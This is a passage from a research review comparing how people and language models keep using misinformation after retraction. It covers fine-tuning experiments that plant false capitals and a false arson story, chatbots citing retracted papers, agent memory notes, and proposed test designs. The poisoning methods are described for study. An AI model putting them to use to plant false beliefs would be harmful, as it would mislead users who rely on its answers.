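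Any two patterns differ on exactly four questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. The table shows three possible patterns and the answers of a hypothetical model.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
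| Model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The correct answers to questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 depend on whether the capital is Paris or Berlin. This model answers 1 and 2 as if the capital were Berlin, and 5 and 6 as if it were Paris. Its answers differ from each of the three patterns on two questions, so the rule breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer. The rule could choose Rome, although the model never learned anything false about Rome. If one more answer matched Berlin, the rule would choose Berlin.

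After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests, which compared the two capitals as endings for simple factual statements. But they chose the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, 2 to 14 percentage points more than for the controls. The training taught the models to complete statements like those in the direct tests, but it may have had much less effect on how they answered other questions.

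A model could answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one.

Whether a model uses a false fact can depend on whether it retrieves that fact before answering. One model had learned the false claim that Chile's capital is Berlin. Asked for Chile's currency, it answered the Chilean peso, but when it had to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions to three models, 63 answers matched the false capital when the models named the capital first, compared with one when they did not.

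### Restoring the fact without restoring the decision

The false capitals persisted through further training on other material. In one experiment, models completed 121 of 165 prompts with the false capital before 2,048 training steps on text that left out the affected countries, and 146 afterward.

Training on the true statements repaired the direct answers. The most striking result comes from one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, in three runs with 11 countries each. Its earlier training had used the false statements in place of the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that had never trained on the false statements reached 88.4% accuracy in the game after the same correction.

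The damage appeared during the correction. Before that, the falsely trained models had picked the right card in 81% to 94% of games. Correction alone did little damage to the control models, so the combination of false training and correction must have caused the harm.

The models had learned the right capital again but could no longer use it to answer this kind of question. Their errors were not continued influence of the false capital. They made about 736 wrong choices in 825 games, and only 25 of those were the false capital. Choosing at random among the seven wrong cards would have produced about 105. The models answered "yes" about half of the time whatever the right answer was. On questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where it doesn't matter which one a model believes, they were right only 39% of the time, compared with 86% for the corrected controls.

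The effect was much smaller in a second experiment with the same model, where the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction restored the direct answers, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models did better than the corrected controls in some runs and worse in others. Some traces of the false capitals remained. When a prompt told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls.

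Keeping the true statements in the training text may have protected the model, but the two experiments differed in other ways. For instance, every false capital in the first experiment was also the true capital of another affected country, so the correction had to rearrange a set of linked facts. The result may not extend to other models. Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to make the decisions after correction even when they had trained only on true statements, so their results can't show what effect the falsehoods had.

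In a small pilot, a corrected model from the second experiment was more reliable when the prompt stated the true capital. It chose the right card on all 55 boards, compared with 43 of 55 when the prompt left the capital out.

### The arson story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen model on those posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The false passages made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

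Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other 8, including a briefing that stated that "13 people were arrested for arson".

The researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

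| Training passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The model learned about the arrests from the wording and only the figure itself from the number, so correcting just the number would leave the story in place. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of an event for longer than its exact details. People also find the story the hardest part to give up, because it fills the gap in their account of the event.

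The comparison is weaker for decisions based on the number. The researchers asked the models how many people had been charged over deliberate fires, and a program checked whether each reply exceeded 50 or 100. As training went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, mostly because models now gave 133. It looks as if the models remembered the gist, that the number was large. But the false posts explain only part of the error, because models trained on neutral text also often gave 133 and made wrong decisions in 68 of 96 cases.

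The corrected posts show what happens when a model reads an accurate version from the start, not when a model that has already learned the false version is corrected. When the researchers added the legal distinctions to the prompt as a correction, none of the 12 answers from models that had read the false posts included a claim of an arrest, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### How people cite papers after retraction

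Many scientific claims are publicly retracted, often years before a model is trained. Researchers keep citing the retracted papers and seldom mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Notorious papers are an exception. In a study they cite, 72% of the 2011–2018 citations of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction.

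Estimates of how much retraction reduces citations vary. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median paper had four citations before retraction and one afterwards, and a retraction label in the title made no clear difference. But in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 78% of the papers were cited after retraction, and 30% had more citations after retraction than before. These counts depend partly on timing, because a paper retracted within months has little time to collect citations before retraction.

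Participants in laboratory studies of continued influence have all read the correction, but many researchers who cite a retracted paper may never have seen one. Of 120 retracted papers sampled in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, only 98 had a clear label on at least one public version. Retracted claims can also spread through other papers. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that traced 161 articles citing work that had drawn on a retracted paper. Of these, 23 relied on the retracted information without citing its source, so checking their references would not have revealed the problem.

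### What chatbots report about retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. They asked it to judge each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers received an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The concerns about all but eight of the papers arose before the model's training data ended.

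The researchers then asked the model whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, repeating each question ten times. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. All ten answers supported the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, which rests on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. However, a retracted claim can still be true, and the study did not compare these claims with similar ones from sound papers. It shows that the model repeats retracted claims, but not how much less often it would repeat them if it had learned of the retractions.

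The researchers had deliberately not asked about retraction outright, "because that's not what a user would do", as Thelwall explained in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly, without internet access. They recognised only 12% to 18% of 161 prominent retracted papers. However, they wrongly called only about 0.1% of sound papers retracted, and they tended to recognise the same retracted papers, so their weights held some information about retractions. The reasons the models gave were often wrong, which resembles remembering that a paper is discredited after forgetting why. Many "no" answers were justified by the absence of any mention of a retraction in the supplied title and abstract, so the models may have checked the prompt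 instead of drawing on what they had learned.

Models usually took a retraction into account when it appeared in the text they were given. In the 2025 study, two of the abstracts supplied to GPT-4o mini were mistakenly retraction notices, and it gave those papers average scores of 1.0 and 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the 2026 study, the three models received the full texts of three papers with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and eight of nine answers correctly called the paper retracted. These samples are very small, but they suggest that the models understood retractions and mainly failed to recall which papers had been retracted.

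### What live search changes

Live search can put a retraction notice into the context window, but only if the search finds it. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four search-based research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and other sources. When tested again two months later, it cited only 5 of the papers, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Much of its earlier failure probably came from missing data in its search engine.

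Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited and five retracted recently. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers, more than any other tool. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

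A tool had to get five answers right to score above zero, so a zero doesn't mean that it recognised no retractions. The overviews are closer to ordinary use. Microsoft Copilot's overviews included 2 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning, and SciSpace's included 8. These figures may understate the errors, because an overview that omitted the paper for an unrelated reason also counted as correct. Labenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the errors came from the search or from the model's use of what it found.

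ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in October 2026. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked it for trustworthy research on two topics. For each, it recommended a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. One of the papers had been retracted more than nine years earlier. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

Search doesn't help when a user supplies a retracted paper without its retraction notice. Tay points out this problem with uploaded PDFs in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. A copy saved before the retraction looks like any other paper unless the tool looks up its status.

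Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking the model's output against retraction databases because, they say, nobody can remove retracted information from a trained model. That claim is too strong given research on unlearning, but looking up a cited paper is easier than changing the weights. However, if a model asserts that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest cheetah without citing a source, there is no reference for a program to look up.

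## Which human mechanisms and remedies carry over, and how to test it

Scientists and chatbots both repeat claims from retracted papers, but they may do so for different reasons. It helps to distinguish three grades of carrying over from people to machines:

- *Same error*: the model makes the mistake that people make, and makes it more often than an identical model that never received the false or misattributed claim.
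- *Same response*: something that increases or reduces the mistake in people does the same in the model.
- *Same cause*: the mistake comes from a corresponding process in both, and altering that process inside the model changes the mistake as the human theory predicts.

The same response in people and agents can have different causes. A warning may make people read more sceptically but help an agent only by stopping it from saving a note. The same task can also measure different processes. Ranjan and colleagues attribute their models' perfect immediate scores on self-generated words to the words still being in the context window, where the models could look up what people have to infer. A shared cause is also hard to establish while psychologists still disagree about the cause in people.

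### A misreading that lingers in people and models

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to testing all three grades. It uses sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first assume that the man hunted the deer, then have to give up this reading at "ran". In a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, people read such a sentence and then completed a fragment like "While the nurse washed". The abandoned reading still influenced what they wrote, as they gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% after a version whose comma prevented the misreading.

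Ding ran the same comparison on 12 models, and seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models showed the reverse of the human pattern. However, many of their completions copied the confusing sentence form, in which the verb has no object and the comma is missing. People had answered aloud, so they had no punctuation to copy. When Ding excluded these completions, all 12 models showed the human pattern. An experimenter who reused the human measure unchanged would have concluded that the error does not carry over.

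To find the cause, Ding then replaced the models' activations for "the deer" with those from the version with the comma. A model computes these activations before it reaches "ran", and later words do not change them. In the two largest models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the replacement removed nearly all of the lingering effect. That identifies a cause in the models, but nobody has shown a corresponding one in people. Ding proposes a human experiment that keeps the start of the sentence fixed and varies how surprising its ending is. The ending should affect how people read later sentences of this kind if they learn from the surprise, but not if the old reading simply stays active.

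### What has carried over so far

Ding also tested explicit corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In the control version, the first sentence was about a dinner, so the model still read the word "Thursday". Across 200 such items, the odds of the withdrawn value relative to the correct one were roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in the control in eight of nine models. The correct day may still have been much more likely, and the models had to complete a direct statement about the meeting rather than draw an inference. Two conflicting statements about one meeting also give slightly more reason to doubt the day than a single statement does.

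In six of the nine models, the old value reached the answer through later text, including the correction. In the other three, the answer depended at least partly on the original sentence. So two models can make the same error for different reasons.

The table gives the nearest machine counterpart of each human mechanism and remedy, with the highest grade that the evidence supports.

| In people | Context window | Memory store | Weights | Grade reached |
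|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging who produced something | Models claim text that a developer inserted | Notes record a third party's claim as the user's | Models rarely know which document taught them a claim | Same response in context (a distinct style helps), same error elsewhere |
| Using a claim to fill a gap | Not tested | A compulsory field brings back the old value | Not tested | Same error |
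| Recalling a claim without its retraction | Old values intrude among many entries | The search returns the old record | Naming the capital first brings back the false one | Same error |
| Not accepting a retraction | Models resist facts that defeat a conclusion | Not tested | Not tested | Same error at most |
| Losing track of a doubtful source | Role markers usually remain | Notes lose the speaker and the doubt | Most sources leave no label | Same error |
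| Believing repeated claims more | Some small models do | Spreading a claim over several messages slightly raises later use | More false statements strengthen a false fact | Same response in some models |
| Remedy: replacement cause | Old values persist beside the new one | The old record competes with the new one | Training on the truth restores direct answers, but not always decisions | None, for lack of a comparison without a replacement |
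| Remedy: warning beforehand | A "Mistake:" label weakens the claim in most models | An instruction not to save it reduces later use | Not tested | Same response |
| Remedy: trusted source | Naming an official source made no clear difference | Not tested separately | A document's credibility matters little | None |

The entry on doubtful sources needs a qualification about the sleeper effect. In their study of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's reuse of unattributed posts with source monitoring failures and the sleeper effect. Losing the source resembles a human source monitoring error. But an absolute sleeper effect requires a claim to become more persuasive over time, and a claim can persist into the next session without doing so.

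Warnings have the best evidence among the remedies. In six of the nine models in Ding's experiment, the old value was less likely when "Mistake:" came before the false statement than when a correction came after it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on agents that save notes. A user asserted a doubtful claim in a first chat, for example that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent then answered questions in a new chat where it had only its notes. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap was still 28.4 points when runs were compared within the same task.

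Mao and colleagues then tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax M3, in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs that had saved nothing (30.0%). On follow-up questions about the same subject, the failure rate was 36.3% with no remedy, 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and 27.8% when the agent had to treat every note as unverified. The results in OpenClaw were similar.

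Editing the note has no direct human counterpart, since nobody can edit another person's memory. But deletion can't explain the whole benefit, because three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to edit them. Agents told to distrust every note failed less often than agents that had saved nothing. The instruction probably made them more cautious in general, as inoculation did when it made people reluctant to name any cause.

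Repeating a false claim next to the truth when correcting it may have opposite effects on people and models. People rely less on the claim when the correction repeats it, whereas some models answered worse when a search returned the old fact along with the new one. However, the experiments are not equivalent, because everyone in the human study had already read the false claim, while the models that did better had never seen the old fact in their context. A fair test would give every model the claim first and vary only whether the correction repeats it.

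### Five experiments that separate the explanations

The five designs below are proposals, though earlier studies have run parts of them. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. "Machine-specific" covers causes that people do not share, such as a database search that misses the retraction. In *StaleBench* (2026), for example, the search returned the old version for 53% of real facts. Old and new versions of a fact mention the same person or thing, so they match a query about equally well, which is enough to explain the result without any lingering belief.

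| Proposed design | Gap-filling | Retrieval | Non-acceptance | Machine-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, invented events | Influence mainly on questions that need a cause | Influence mainly on questions that bring the claim to mind | Influence only where the retraction seems doubtful | No influence when the full text is in the window |
| New cause crossed with deletion | The new cause removes most influence | Deletion removes most influence | Deletion removes most influence, and the new cause helps if it makes the retraction convincing | Influence survives both if a saved plan contains the claim |
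| Elapsed time crossed with amount of text | Neither matters | Intervening material matters, and in people time may too | Neither matters, unless the dates give a reason for doubt | Sudden rise when text exceeds a limit or a scheduled rewrite runs |
| Swapped source labels | Little effect | Little effect, unless a label makes a message easier to recall | A trusted corrector greatly reduces influence | The role marker or position matters more than the named source |
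| Memory check before scoring | Influence in runs that pass the check | Influence falls if the check comes just before the question | Influence in runs that recall the retraction but reject it | Influence only in runs that fail the check |

#### The three-group task with invented events

People and models would read the same short report about a fictional event. For example, stock in a cold store thaws overnight. An early message says that a guard switched off the compressor, and a later one retracts this. One group reads both messages, another reads only the claim, and a control group reads neither. A fourth group should read only the retraction, because even a denial mentions the guard. These groups provide the values for the influence index. Some of the questions, but not all, should require a cause to answer.

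Researchers have also run versions of this comparison on information in the context window and in the weights. For the context window, Ding used a dinner sentence to control for mention, but had no group without a correction. For the weights, the arson experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* had three groups, but none was trained first on the false posts and then on the corrected ones.

#### A new cause crossed with deletion

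Suppose an agent investigating the thawed stock reads a claim about the guard, then saves the claim and a plan to interview the guard first. The experimenter then tells the agent that the earlier report about the cause was wrong, without mentioning the guard. The experimenter varies whether to add to this retraction that a lightning strike cut the power, and whether to keep or delete the original record. The saved plan stays in all four conditions.

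Each condition needs its own control group that never reads about the guard, because learning of the lightning makes everyone less likely to guess that a guard was responsible. In an invented example, 40% of answers blame the guard after the retraction alone, compared with 10% in the control group, so the excess is 30 percentage points. With the lightning added, the figures are 10% and 4%, so the excess is 6 points. The table uses invented numbers to show the excess in all four conditions for three possible outcomes.

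| Main cause of the error | Record kept | Record kept, lightning added | Record deleted | Record deleted, lightning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 30 | 6 | 26 | 5 |
| Retrieval of the original record | 30 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| The saved plan | 30 | 27 | 28 | 26 |

In the gap-filling row, adding the lightning reduces the excess by an average of $(24+21)/2 = 22.5$ points, while deletion reduces it by $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. The agent could still take the guard from its plan, but it rarely does once it has another explanation. In the retrieval row, adding the lightning reduces the excess by 5.5 points and deletion reduces it by 21.5. In the last row, neither reduces the excess much, so the experimenter should delete the plan next. If the excess then disappears, the plan caused it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes the same danger in agents whose users correct an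 answer but leave the faulty record and everything derived from it in place.

The design cannot separate retrieval from non-acceptance, because an agent that rejects the retraction would also stop blaming the guard once the original record was gone. Swapping the sources is a better test of that.

With 400 independent answers per group, the 95% interval around an excess of 30 points would extend about 6 points either way. That is narrow enough to distinguish 30 from 6, but not from 27. Repeated answers to one story are not independent, so the experiment needs many stories. The contrast between the van crash and the warehouse fire showed the same need in people.

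The deletion also needs its own checks. *PhysScope* (2026), a study of a system that solves physics problems from a stored description, found that a harmless edit to the memory changed accuracy by only 0.01 points, while corrupting a premise lowered it by 8.35 points. Editing alone therefore did not cause the drop. In three of the models tested, only 44% to 51% of the runs that added information passed it to a later call, so an experimenter should also confirm what text the model received.

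The experimenter should rerun the model on the edited text from the beginning. If the experimenter instead removes only the original sentence's entries from the key-value cache, the entries for later words may still contain the claim, as they did in six of Ding's models.

Telling a model to forget something leaves the record in place, and such instructions have had mixed results. They barely helped in Wang and Sun's experiment. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, had more success with Gemini 2.5 models. In their tasks, a user might ask for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and then explain that the review is an engineering postmortem, not a board meeting. An instruction to discard earlier assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the wrong reading. The test was small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro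 graded the answers.

Gap-filling can't be the only reason models keep using withdrawn information. The user's clarification in Lin and colleagues' study always supplied the right reading, just as Ding's corrections supplied the right day, yet traces of the old information often remained. Neither study included a correction without a replacement, so they do not show how much the replacement helped.

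#### Elapsed time crossed with amount of text

A person who waits a month also has a month of new experiences, but for an agent, elapsed time and the amount of new text can vary separately. A saved conversation stays the same for a month unless a program rewrites it, and an agent can receive 50,000 words between a claim and a question within a minute. An experimenter could vary both by giving one group of agents little text between the claim and the final question and another group a lot, and dating the question either the same day or a month later. People could wait the same two intervals while reading different amounts of related material.

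The filler must carry no evidence about the claim. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used messages that ask the model to continue but add no evidence, authority or correction. However, its scripted replies include "I will keep evaluating the factual claim", which could act as a reminder. Text on an unrelated subject would be safer. The experimenter should also check that the conversation fits in the context window, because otherwise the software may have dropped the retraction.

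#### Swapped source labels

In this test, the claim and the retraction keep the same wording, and only the speakers change. In one version the site's engineer blames the guard and an anonymous caller withdraws the claim, and in another they swap roles. Half of the participants learn who is speaking before each message and half only afterwards, because people used a speaker's credibility mainly when they knew it in advance.

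The wording should stay constant when the source changes, because a source is often paired with a confident tone. The false answers in *Knowledge After Collapse* range from "I remember learning this before" to "According to the official source", so a stronger effect of the official version could come from the source or the tone. The experimenter should also vary whether the correction arrives in a user message or a system message. If a model follows the system message regardless of whom it quotes, the message's role marker is influencing the model more than the credibility of the person quoted.

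#### Checking memory before scoring inference

Asking people about a retraction also reminds them of it. With a model, the experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation before either question, then asking one copy about the retraction and the other the inference question. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) already asks its three kinds of question in separate calls. Adding a version that asks about the retraction first, in the same conversation as the inference question, would test the retrieval explanation. If the retracted information influences answers less in that version than in the separate copies, the model had the retraction available but did not retrieve it when asked only the inference question.

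The check should also test whether the model accepts the retraction as correct. Agents with memory stores need a further comparison. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) compares an agent's answers to the same question after two versions of a conversation, one with a request to forget a fact and one without. If the agent can't answer in either case, it probably never stored the fact, so its failure to answer isn't evidence that it forgot.

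A model that passes the check may still not revise its work. In Lin and colleagues' coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their behaviour in only 86.4% of cases. In the writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised in 94.3%. Experimenters should therefore report results for all runs as well as for those that pass, because a remedy could otherwise look effective merely by changing which runs pass.

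### Models that know the experiment

The invented events matter because a model may have read about the warehouse fire task, including its usual result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examined this problem with other classic experiments. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook materials or invented ones with the same structure. The table shows the results for one model, gpt-oss-120B.

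| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a group's wrong answer | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Pull of an arbitrary number (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Change in choices between gain and loss wording | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Continuing because of past spending | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

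The model followed the group only when the prompt named the experiment, and sometimes stated the correct answer before overriding it. This looks more like acting out a known result than yielding to pressure. Two Llama models almost never followed the group under these conditions. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, it followed the group in 46.2% of the named textbook trials but only 3.8% of the invented ones, which suggests it recalled the famous study.

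The three-group task should therefore include named and unnamed versions, and use both the warehouse story and new stories. It should leave out descriptions of the model's personality, since one such sentence could determine the result. Bose also suggests giving a false name, for example calling a conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model then produced the anchoring result, it would be following the label. Nobody has yet run that control in this series.

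The second row of the table shows a drawback of invented materials. The model ignored an arbitrary number when it already knew the answer, but gave an answer close to that number when the quantity was invented and the prompt contained no other relevant information. Bose notes that using the only available information may be reasonable. Relying on a retracted claim about a cold store may likewise be reasonable when the model knows nothing else about the store. The stories should therefore include some ordinary background, such as how often compressors fail, so that a model has better information to reason from.

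### Ratings that rise for other reasons

A higher truth rating for a repeated statement may reflect a general liking for familiar material. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, asked four models to act as social media users. Each model saw five news feeds that shared one statement, then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

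| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Truth ratings alone would not distinguish Gemma from Qwen, because repetition raised them in both models. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, so a general preference for repeated statements better explains its result. Bouleimen and colleagues count only Gemma's result as a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Some of that rise may still reflect a general preference, since Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also went up. Repetition had no reliable effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings. These are small models, and the surrounding posts accounted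 for about as much variation in the ratings as the statements themselves.

A test of continued influence should likewise ask about qualities unrelated to the retracted claim. If a retracted claim about the guard raises ratings of how interesting the guard is as much as it raises ratings of the guard's guilt, mere exposure is enough to explain the result. It also helps to ask for choices, such as whom to interview first.

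### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

Two models can give the same answer and differ in how easily they would change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, demonstrated this with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses expects heads on the next toss with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

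You can't tell from an estimate alone how much evidence supports it. An observer who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate the probability of heads at 0.5. After 16 more tosses with 4 heads, the first observer's estimate falls to $(1+4+1)/(2+16+2) = 0.30$, while the second's falls only to $(20+4+1)/(40+16+2) \approx 0.43$.

Li and colleagues measured that support by how strongly an old belief resisted new tosses. They gave nine open-weight models the same 64 tosses, either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. But the full sequence had the weight of only 20 to 53 new tosses, and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151, depending on the model and the question. Larger models did no better. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67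 new tosses. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the full sequence.

So an agent that replaces its records with a summary may give the same answers at first but respond differently to a later correction. Li and colleagues did not test memory stores or fine-tuned models, but their method would suit the deletion experiment. After the retraction, an agent that deleted the record about the guard and one that marked it as withdrawn may both answer that the cause is unknown. The experimenter could then show both agents an old copy of the withdrawn message. The agent that kept the marked record should match the message to it and change its answer little. The agent that deleted the record has nothing to show that the message was withdrawn, and may accept it again.
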